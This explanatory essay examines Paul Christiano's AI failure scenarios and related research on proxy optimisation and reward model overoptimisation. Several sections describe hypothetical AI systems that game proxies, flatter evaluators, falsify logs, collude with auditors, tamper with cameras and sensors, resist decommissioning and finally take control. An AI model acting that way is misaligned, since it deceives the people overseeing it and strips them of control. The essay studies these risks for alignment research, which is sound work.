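# Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like": AI That Improves Every Measure of Human Welfare While People Lose Control

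## The scenario and the essays it comes from

"What failure looks like" is a scenario in which people lose control of their society to AI systems while the usual measures of human welfare keep improving. Companies, police forces and governments hand more and more of their work to AI. Incomes rise, reported crime falls, and surveys show people growing more satisfied with their lives. Some of that improvement is real, but a growing share comes from deceiving and manipulating the people the figures describe. By the time many of them suspect this, they can no longer change course. In a darker part of the scenario, some AI systems have been accumulating power all along and stop cooperating in a crisis.

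Paul Christiano, who wrote the scenario, finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, he contributed foundational work on training AI from human feedback, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's centre for AI standards.

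Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. It is short and mostly abstract. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from April 2021, follows one imagined future in far more detail. He claimed little originality for either. In 2019 he wrote that none of the concerns was new, and in 2021 he credited a wider community that had been refining such stories for years. What he wanted to replace was the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. (*You Get About Five Words*, a LessWrong post by Raymond Arnold with a similar-sounding title to the essay's first part, "You get what you measure", is about how little of a message survives mass communication and is not the source of this scenario.)

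### Training against a score

The scenario depends on how developers make AI models. A modern model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers let the network attempt a task, score the attempt, and use a procedure called gradient descent to change each number slightly to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. They choose the task and how to score it, but not the internal workings that result, which they mostly cannot interpret.

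Developers use human ratings to train a model to give helpful answers or sensible plans, because no formula can score these the way a program scores a game. People rate samples of the model's output, and the developers train a separate model to predict those ratings. They then train the original model to produce whatever earns a high predicted rating, so a limited number of human judgements can supply a practically unlimited number of scores. In an earlier piece, which a commenter quoted under the 2019 essay, Christiano described the same method for an AI that acts in the world. People would see a sequence of actions and its predicted results on a screen and score them. He was already confident that a world that looks appealing on screen is not the same as a good world.

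A rating of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, and profit is a proxy for value to customers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

A strategy's score can be written as S = V + E, where V is what the strategy is really worth and E is everything else that affects the score. Picking the strategy with the highest S means selecting partly for V and partly for E. How much harm this does depends on how much each can vary. A police force can improve its policing only so much in a year, but it can push the number of complaints close to zero if it finds a way to discourage them. A strong search over millions of strategies will probably find that option, though a weak search over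 familiar ones may never do so.

A commenter on the 2019 essay pointed to a small, real example, a video of an AI system steering a boat in a racing game. The system was rewarded for picking up power-ups, and the behaviour that earned the most reward did not complete the race properly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Anyone who watches the video can see the problem, but Christiano's scenario concerns tasks where people can no longer detect such problems by watching.

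### A whimper and a bang

Part I of the 2019 essay, "You get what you measure", describes a slow loss of control. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so progress on easily measured goals outpaces progress on others. For example, reported crime falls faster than actual crime, and wealth on paper grows faster than people's actual command over resources. For a while, people notice these gaps and close them by improving the measures or banning particular abuses. Then the economy becomes too complicated for people to do this unaided, so they hand that job to AI systems too. Developers train those systems on another measure, which also diverges from what people want.

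Christiano expects many people to sense vaguely that things have gone wrong, but he does not expect a day when everyone agrees that they have. Some people push for reform without knowing quite what to aim at. A state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether the purposes AI systems serve are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and meanwhile people do get richer. Over time, human reasoning loses out to manipulation that improves continuously by trial and error, until human intentions are only one force among many. He calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

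Part II, "influence-seeking behavior is scary", is about behavior that training might produce by accident. A training run in effect tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that understands the world well and tends to expand its own power would score well too, because scoring well is how a system gets deployed and trusted. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

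For a long time, influence-seeking systems would be hard to tell from good ones. They would earn money for their owners, give reasonable policy advice and try to help people feel happy. Occasionally one would fail visibly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. The serious danger begins once society relies on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop doing their jobs at about the same time. Then an influence-seeking system may have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour, and a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off the correlated failure. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", but he also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that no person or machine carries it out.

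Both endings can occur in the same history. People who can judge AI systems only by measured results will give more authority to whatever delivers those results, and an influence-seeking system will deliver them as long as doing so helps it gain influence. The gradual loss of control therefore gives such systems a chance to gain power and makes them harder to detect. Christiano describes a rapid "phase transition" from the world of Part I to a much worse one. He also doesn't think an observer could always tell the two endings apart. If an automated police force starts seizing resources and resisting attempts to decommission it, its proxy may have broken down completely, or it may never have been pursuing the proxy.

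In the comments, Christiano conceded that Part I gives a misleading impression of how long events would take. He said the most misleading part was its last sentence, which looks ahead to humanity spreading through the stars. The period of comfortable decline could seem brief to an onlooker, with an open takeover following in perhaps a year or so. He focused on the slow part because he thinks it contains the last moments when people could still have done something. He therefore did not mean the essay as a forecast of decades of prosperous drift.

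### Where the wrong goal comes from

Researchers distinguish two ways training can leave an AI system with the wrong goal. In an outer alignment failure, the system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective is not what people wanted. The racing boat is an example. In an inner alignment failure, the system learns a different goal that happened to go along with high scores during training. Evolution is the usual analogy. Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator* explains that selection for genetic fitness produced human brains, whose hopes and fears often have nothing to do with fitness and sometimes work against it, as with birth control.

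The distinction fits the 2019 essay fairly well. In a short summary, the researcher Sam Clarke writes that the systems in Part I have learned the easily measured objective itself, while those in Part II have learned an unrelated goal, such as avoiding shutdown, that influence helps them achieve. Clarke also doubts that human ratings remove the Part I problem, because a model that learns from ratings may learn to do what the raters will rate highly, which is still a proxy.

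He also corrects a misreading that he says he had shared with another AI researcher, Richard Ngo. Both had thought Part I was about narrow tools with no goals of their own, but Christiano meant the AI systems in the two parts to be equally general and equally capable of pursuing goals. The systems differ in how the goals they learned in training carry over to new situations. The misreading makes Part I easier to dismiss, since a world run by crude software that optimizes metrics sounds like something a competent regulator could fix.

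In his 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano isolates the outer failure by stipulating that inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. He imagines an economy of automated factories, investment funds and armies that people can judge only by results. He also makes alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales, a long way from his central guess. He doubted that society would be so capable and united, and thought a messier collapse was likely, with AI systems committing widespread fraud much earlier. He also expected some researchers, such as some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find this particular route to failure very implausible.

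Christiano tells this story partly because he cares about outer alignment in particular, and partly because a simpler story is easier to examine. If a catastrophe can happen even though every system keeps trying to make things look good by human standards, then the argument doesn't require systems that secretly pursue other goals. Christiano also sketches a variant that includes them, in which an AI system with some arbitrary goal of its own does well in training so as to have power to use later. He thinks that version would usually fail sooner.

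### What "influence" means

The word "influence" has confused readers from the start. In a 2019 Vox article about the essay, Dylan Matthews took it to mean influence over other people. On his reading, machine learning will tend to produce programs that are extremely good at swaying people, because achieving a goal often requires winning people over, as a founder must do with investors and engineers, and the sponsor of a bill with members of Congress.

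Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that this leaves out military force, and Christiano agreed that the article had made a mistake. Christiano counts control of the military as a central example of "influence", but he admitted that the word probably gives people the wrong idea. He still preferred it to "power" because it is more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is.

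The misreading changes Christiano's mechanism as well as his vocabulary. Matthews has AI systems learning persuasion because it is useful, while Christiano argues from selection. Something that tends to expand its own influence ends up with more of it, and can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds it back. His examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Persuasion is one means of gaining influence, along with money, official permissions and force. Matthews also suggested that pursuing influence would make an AI system worse at its assigned task. Christiano replied that a system might do its job very well until its interests conflict with people's, and that the real problem is that people would then face something much more capable than they are.

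Christiano later put the idea more plainly in a lecture in Toronto that November, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*. He defined an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as a private person trying to stop the US military.

### The conditions

Christiano wrote the 2019 essay to describe what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. Such an AI may still make mistakes, and its users may still want foolish things. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, listed several dangers it did not seem to cover, including AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane and groups that use obedient AI to build terrible utopias. Christiano classed those two as separate problems. Dai was not persuaded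 about the propaganda, which looked to him like an extreme case of getting what you can measure, and it is hard to see how to separate the two.

Intent alignment remains unsolved, though today's models can make it look solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late-2025 post adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. But developers can still check much of what these models do, and both of Christiano's essays are about the time when they no longer can.

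He also assumes that AI is in wide use across the economy and government before things go wrong, which requires that progress not be extremely fast. Under the usual test, given in a LessWrong summary of the discussion (2020), a takeoff is "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. In the 2021 story, Christiano guessed that between 3 and 30 years would separate a "kind-of-weird world" from runaway technological change, and he set the story near the 3-year end. He thought the situation would be much scarier with faster progress and much less scary with slower progress, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

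If AI progress is fast enough, wide deployment never happens. Christiano wrote in 2019 that the basic problems would then be much the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world, and events would look more like the stock image he was arguing against. Progress that fast has become a less remote possibility. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence that soon would leave very little time for the companies, police forces and ministries in the original scenario to adopt AI widely.

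## Why trial and error favours goals that can be measured

Christiano's argument in *What failure looks like* begins with what trial and error can and cannot do. In his example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works, or can build a good model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find what would win his vote. Both methods depend on quickly measuring whether an attempt succeeds. A campaign that can test its methods on a million voters like Bob can learn a great deal in a week.

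Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder by trial and error. He needs to know whether her victory would help bring about the kind of society he wants, and he can't find that out by experiment before election day. The effects would appear over years, mixed with those of everything else that happened, and by then Bob may want a different kind of society. Christiano thinks that for such tasks, the helper has to understand why its advice should lead to good results. Data still helps, but the helper also has to understand what to learn from it.

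Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way.

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Cutting reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

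The goals on the left have some value, and they usually go along with the ones on the right. People and institutions already find the goals on the left easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap.

Christiano's argument depends on two claims. The first is that AI improves faster at whatever people can score quickly. This alone would leave goals that are harder to score neglected but no worse off than before. The second is that anyone who optimizes a score hard enough eventually makes things worse by the standard people actually care about. A mathematical model supports the second claim.

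### How a proxy turns harmful

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, each a number for how much there is of some good thing. People's utility, U, measures how well off they are overall and rises with every attribute. A machine receives a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and changes the world step by step to push the proxy as high as possible. The attributes draw on shared resources, so a cost function C also rises with every attribute, and the machine can reach only states where C is at most zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

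If the machine's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose the machine has stopped while some unmeasured attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that could be used to improve a measured attribute and raise the proxy, so the machine had not yet reached the proxy's maximum. This holds even without malice, and even if the proxy correctly weighs the attributes it counts.

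Driving an unmeasured attribute to its minimum is not always bad for people, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either not feasible with the available resources or one that people would hate. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy C ≤ 0 must be compact, or closed and bounded.) When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will push utility below any given level, provided the minimum value of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. When it fails, this is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy. The main way to satisfy the condition is through diminishing returns, where the utility an attribute adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

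Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Every other pair of attributes led to the same eventual loss.

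A made-up example with two attributes shows where the early gains come from. Let m be the measured attribute and u the unmeasured one, with m + u ≤ 10. Let U = ln m + ln u, so that each attribute has diminishing returns.

| Stage | m | u | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Idle resources used up | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| Resources taken from u | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Almost nothing left of u | 9.9 | 0.1 | -0.01 |

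Half of the budget is unused at the start, so m can rise from 1 to 6 without reducing u, and people really are better off. After that, every gain in m comes out of u. The best state the budget allows is 5 of each, with U at 3.22. The optimiser passes close to it, but m keeps rising as before, so watching m doesn't reveal that U has started to fall. U does not drop below its starting value until m passes about 9.6. Until then, anyone who compares the present with the starting point will find that life has improved, even while it is getting worse from one year to the next. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will really be getting richer for a while.

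This result depends a good deal on the budget being fixed. If the economy grows until the budget is 100, and the optimiser again leaves 0.1 of u, U is 2.30, which is still higher than at the start. Growth can make up for a lot of neglect, as long as people can live with what is left of u.

### When a proxy does not fail

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about floors but argues that the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. If they start with 2 of each, for a total of 4, fully optimising happiness leaves them with no beauty but a total of about 4.25, so they are slightly better off. If they start with 3 of each, they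 end at the same 4.25, down from 6.

This assumption is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth shows a proxy can go wrong in the same way even if there is.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* assumes that every state that is best for people keeps at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum. This implies that fully optimising the proxy misses the best outcome, though people may still end up better off than they began. *Actual Balance* is a stronger assumption. It holds that some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today, and that any reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this assumption, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

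Actual Balance seems to measure the right thing, because it makes the answer depend on where people start. In the two-attribute case, suppose some law or physical limit stops u from falling below 1. The optimiser then ends with u at 1 and the other attribute at 9, where U is 2.20. People who began with U at 1.39 gain, and people who began at 3.18 lose. Similarly, a crude target for reported crime might help a country with dreadful policing, but a country with decent policing has more to lose from it.

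A proxy can be safe to push hard when something protects the unmeasured attributes, or when people start from a poor enough position. It can also be safe when the measured attribute is the better use of resources no matter how much of it there already is. In Neth's example, two attributes take the same resources to produce but one is worth twice as much, so putting everything into the more valuable one is right. An optimiser's lack of control can also help, because other forces may prevent it from pushing any attribute to its minimum. These results all describe the long run, and the model doesn't specify how soon the harm arrives, so a proxy that people abandon in time may do only good.

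Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two fixes. One is to have the machine hold every unmeasured attribute constant, so that it can raise the proxy only in ways that also raise utility. The other is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it always counts the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine may destroy any amount of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off at once.

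Neth objects that both repairs assume away the problem. To hold an attribute constant, or to know how much it matters now, someone has to measure it, and people use proxies because they can't. He prefers a more modest rule, under which people optimise the proxy, watch whether life in general seems to be getting better or worse, and stop if it gets worse. This requires much less knowledge, but it still fails if the damage shows up late, or if people can't tell whether the optimiser or something else caused it. Christiano expects people to patch their proxies for a while in roughly this way, but of these two problems, his scenario makes late damage the more serious.

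### Reward models pushed too far

AI developers met a small version of the same problem with the reward model, a proxy that predicts how people will rate a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes the predicted rating too high.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive for the number of measurements needed. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the labels were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiments then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, called the gold reward. Some used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the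 language model by trial and error, and others used "best-of-n", which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. Gao and colleagues tracked the amount of optimisation with d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they began (the KL divergence). For best-of-n the gold reward followed

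R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one and did not over-optimise more.

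Random error in the ratings doesn't fully explain the downturn. If an answer's real worth and the error in its score are independent and each follows a bell curve, picking higher-scoring answers still raises real worth on average, though by less than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better. That holds for answers of ordinary length, but a strong search for high scores will find extremely long ones, for which it no longer holds.

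This is good evidence that the curve in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can appear in real neural networks, but it covers only part of Christiano's worry. The gold reward was a model's score, so the experiment could not show any gap between what raters approve of and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold once models could.

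Later work has found the same effect in training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's preferences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve Gao fitted for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

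Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They proved that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K passes about log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relationship between the gain and M closely fitted the results.

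Because of the logarithm, collecting more ratings improves safety only slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The proof assumes, however, that people choose all the comparisons in advance. Gao and colleagues estimated, under some simplifying assumptions, that training a fresh reward model k times along the way adds an amount proportional to log k. Updating the proxy therefore helps here too, but with diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues credit several earlier papers with showing that more cautious scoring can reduce the damage.

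### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

Christiano's claim about speed is much easier to test now than it was in 2019. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within moments. Reinforcement learning drove much of that progress, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Its example is choosing a new research direction, which is difficult for the same reason as advising Bob.

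METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for a chart of how long a task leading models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

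OpenAI described a similar division of labour in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

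In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such internal figures with estimates of task length extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks agents completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and he found that the gap was growing. However, his comparison concerns how messy real work is, and a messy task can still have a result that is easy to check.

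Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. This is strong evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would take repeated tests of both kinds of task, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to run theirs regularly.

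Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at unverifiable tasks with AI failing to improve at them. His best example is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, which compares how models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On a test of how efficiently models design AI experiments, progress sped up around the start of 2026.

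Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over, and partly because checking is a matter of degree. If an answer takes longer to score, the usual training methods still work, but more slowly.

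Todd's argument about trends is stronger, since he has several years of data on some of these tasks and Kapoor and colleagues have a first round of results. METR's finding on philosophical arguments doesn't contradict him either, because a model can be below human level and still be catching up. But some of his examples are less relevant to Christiano's claim. He notes that AI-generated books now earn about 10% of book revenue, and that readers in a newspaper quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Sales and readers' preferences belong in the left-hand column of Christiano's table. They show that AI is getting better at producing what people choose, which nobody in this debate disputes.

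The expert-scored benchmarks come closer to the right-hand column, and they are evidence against any simple version of Christiano's claim in which AI stops improving wherever a computer can't check the answer. They can't settle the question, because any test of progress on a hard-to-measure goal has to measure something. For philosophical arguments, the measure is agreement with experts, which is a good proxy as long as the experts are right and nobody trains AI too heavily on their scores. Todd expects developers to close the remaining gap with much the same training methods. If they do so by training on experts' scores, those scores become the target, and the curve that Gao and colleagues found becomes relevant again.

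## How people come to judge AI by results they cannot explain

An expert has to understand an argument to score it. Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, starts while people can still understand most of what AI produces and continues past the point where they can't. Machine learning begins to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. AI systems write code, design robots and pick investments, relying partly on audits prepared by other AI systems. Investors don't know whether the boom is a bubble, but they can see solar farms being built. At this stage, developers can train an AI to design factories by asking people which designs look good, because people can understand the reasons for a design.

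Then the work becomes too complex for people to understand. They no longer know exactly what the robots in a factory are doing, so they can't say whether a design gives up too much quality to save money. The case for an investment rests on strange claims about the whole economy over the next six months. Nobody can picture a battle in which each side tries to shoot down billions of drones. But people can still see that companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, savers' balances rise, and American cities survive elaborate war games. So they stop asking AI systems for plans they can approve, and train them on outcomes instead.

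In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) compared judging AI by its results to selecting organisms by how well they do, regardless of how they make decisions. He didn't think ignorance was bad in itself. He couldn't explain what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse either, but he trusted that somebody had reasons for arranging it that way. In his scenario, however, eventually no human knows the reasons.

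### Frauds, cameras and auditors

Training AI on outcomes soon causes failures that people can see. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the account looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw from it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter without earning the revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine.

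These problems are easy to fix. Developers add a large penalty for any fraud that comes to light later, replace the first audit with the corrected one, and check on the city by satellite. AI systems learn that an early figure is only an indication of their final grade, which also depends on whether anything looks wrong the following year. Nobody has a reason to use crude systems that would cheat immediately, so those systems disappear.

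In his 2023 talk, Christiano explained why a penalty might not teach honesty. Suppose an AI system disables a server and people give it a low reward. The system might learn not to disable servers, or it might learn to make sure that nobody ever gives it a low reward for doing so. Both policies avoid the penalty, and he said it was very unclear which one gradient descent would produce. He listed ways of cheating, from least to most ambitious: flattering the evaluator, writing code that fools simple tests, falsifying logs, and replacing the program an engineer uses to inspect a machine remotely. He didn't expect AI systems to move steadily up this list, because once people respond to cheating, a system that cheats by half-measures is making a mistake. The small scandals would therefore stop under either policy.

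In the 2021 story, people keep making it harder to cheat. They audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices, and add a hundred more cameras in case someone corrupts the first. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone knowing who sent them, every city needs automated defences, and governments bring in rules that make attacks traceable. People don't really understand those rules or the surveillance behind them, but they know that if a drone causes trouble in their city, somebody will have to pay for it. In effect, every AI in the world now faces a penalty for any harm that people can detect and trace. By then, AI systems also build and maintain the sensors, bookkeeping and law enforcement that the penalty depends on. People can't tell what treaties between states really do either, so they judge them by the fact that nobody is dying.

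### Why measured welfare keeps rising

People in the story become better educated, healthier and happier "in every way they can measure". They have beautiful new homes and very good AI tutors. This happens because each AI system predicts how a plan will look to people afterwards, including through their auditors and cameras, and drops any plan that would lead to complaints or to unhappiness that a survey could detect.

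Suppose that of 100 possible plans, 60 are good, 39 do harm that people would eventually notice, and 1 does harm that no report would ever record. Rejecting every plan that would draw complaints removes the 39 and cuts the share of harmful plans from 40 in 100 to 1 in 61, so a plan picked at random from the rest would be fairly safe. But the AI systems pick the plan with the best predicted record, and faking an excellent record may be easier than earning one. If so, a strong enough search will find the remaining harmful plan. Other proxies fail in much the same way, but here people don't make the complaints that would normally reveal the failure.

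*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 technical report from the Alignment Research Center, isolates this problem. Suppose one AI model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model has information about the tampering that would change people's minds about the plan, and the open problem is how to train it to report that information. People can reward a truthful answer if they can check it, but they most need the answer when the footage is all they have.

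### Why people can't just build better sensors

People in the story have AI design better sensors, but Christiano argues that these systems "must optimize some metric we can already measure". Developers who want an AI to design a better fraud detector need a way to score detectors. They can check whether a new one agrees with the existing ones, or whether it catches every kind of fraud on record. A detector that would also catch a kind of fraud nobody has thought of scores no higher, because the records contain no examples of it. Such problems can be found only if someone anticipates them by thinking about them and finds a new way to look for them. That has always been slow, and by the end of the story it is far too slow to keep up with the automated economy.

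People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger. At first the warnings make sense and lead to real changes. But a model trained to find scary stories will always find some, and people gradually lose the ability to tell real dangers from bogus ones. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem, while more sceptical ones always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way that a person would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of machines they can't understand, and they can follow a component along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

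Eventually the whole detection system fails. Machines plant security flaws in sensors, or destroy sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres, replace the training data with perfect news for ever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. None of this appears in the reports. Any catastrophe that would show up on camera would also have shown up in the forecasts, and the AI systems would have avoided it, so only catastrophes that leave the reports looking good can still happen.

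When a commenter asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each machine was looking for plans that people would judge to be good in hindsight, and together the machines achieved that. None of them was trying to help people and failing because of the others.

### Doubts about the story

Christiano considered the story far from the most likely outcome. He explained in the comments that he expects a better one, mainly because he thinks people will have much more time to work on these problems.

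Christiano also wrote that one of the least realistic parts of the story is its assumption that AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people. A system might instead aim only to raise the scores used in its own training. It would then need to seize only the hardware it runs on, not every sensor in the world. A system with some unrelated goal would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controls. Both kinds of system might leave more room for a technical solution, but building more sensors would be much less useful against them.

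The story reminded one reader of the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis, and they found it read much the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI". The comparison fits the middle of the story well, when people own things because they make money, without being able to explain them. The ending is different, because in 2008 the losses showed up in the banks' accounts and everyone found out.

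Another reader asked why inspector AIs wouldn't prevent the ending, since they could earn a large reward by exposing a plan to seize the world's cameras. Christiano agreed that they would expose it if they could explain it to people, because developers would train some systems to do that. The ending therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad even after an inspector has pointed out every problem with it. Such a plan might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on new AI systems that people can judge only from predictions of what they will do. Testing it by experiment or simulation might cost far too much. An inspector rewarded for convincing people would gain nothing by reporting such a plan.

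The AI systems wouldn't have to conspire for this to happen. Christiano imagines them competing constantly, as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King would, but many of them would still benefit if humans were deluded. Even so, the story assumes a lot by having such a plan survive every honest explanation, and he said this was one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. Given several years and a reasonably competent society, he thought it more likely that AI systems would solve alignment in time or help people reach a safer arrangement.

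Wei Dai asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who is right. Christiano replied that developers in the story do train their AI systems with debate or better methods, but he wasn't sure that any of these would change how events unfold. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would prove too hard. This is more an assumption than an argument, and the story depends on it. If AI could reliably help people evaluate plans they don't understand, most of the story would not happen.

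Dai also raised the danger of AI-powered propaganda again, and asked why it wouldn't drive people mad long before the end. Christiano expected automated assistants to read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intended. He thought recognising a manipulative message took about as much skill as writing one, since a defender could predict its effect as well as the attacker could. Dai countered with the example of an AI that imitates a normal conversation about ethics and slowly steers it towards a particular conclusion. If the error is philosophical, neither the target nor the target's own AI may be able to find it. Christiano thought a good defender would eventually notice that the errors kept pushing in the same direction, though this would be harder when the right answer depended on things that only other people knew. He also preferred to leave hard moral questions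 until the technological upheaval was over. That may be sensible, but it means relying less on AI helpers for the questions where people are least able to check them.

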